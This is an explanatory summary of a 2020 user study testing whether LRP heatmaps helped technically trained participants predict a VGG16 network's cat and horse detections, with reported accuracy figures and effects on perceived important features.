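*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) asked 64 people with technical backgrounds to predict whether a VGG16 network would detect a cat or a horse in 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants saw 12 similar training images and whether the network had classified them correctly. Half the participants also saw heatmaps for these training images, but not for the photograph itself. The study therefore tested whether adding heatmaps to similar examples improved people's predictions, but did not compare heatmaps with examples.

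Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) produces heatmaps by passing a score back through the network using its own rules instead of the ordinary gradient. People who saw LRP heatmaps predicted the network's answer correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who did not. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). Showing the network's class scores made no significant difference.

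Both groups did worse than they would have by always predicting that the network would detect the animal, which would have been right for ten of the 14 photographs (71%), although participants had no way of knowing that. Across both groups, accuracy was 79.4% when the network had correctly found an animal, but only 46.9% when it reported one that wasn't there and 36.7% when it missed one. Participants expected the network to be right 67.3% of the time, but it was right for only 42.9% of the photographs. Alqaraawi and colleagues caution that they did not design the study to compare these cases, but the results provide little evidence that the heatmaps made errors easy to anticipate.

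The heatmaps did change which features people thought were important. Participants listed what they thought the network was sensitive to. Features of the animal, such as its legs or outline, made up 83.9% of the answers from those who saw heatmaps and 54.6% from those who did not. People with heatmaps mentioned colour and background less often. That may be a disadvantage if the network depends on overall brightness or contrast, because a heatmap can't assign these properties to particular pixels.
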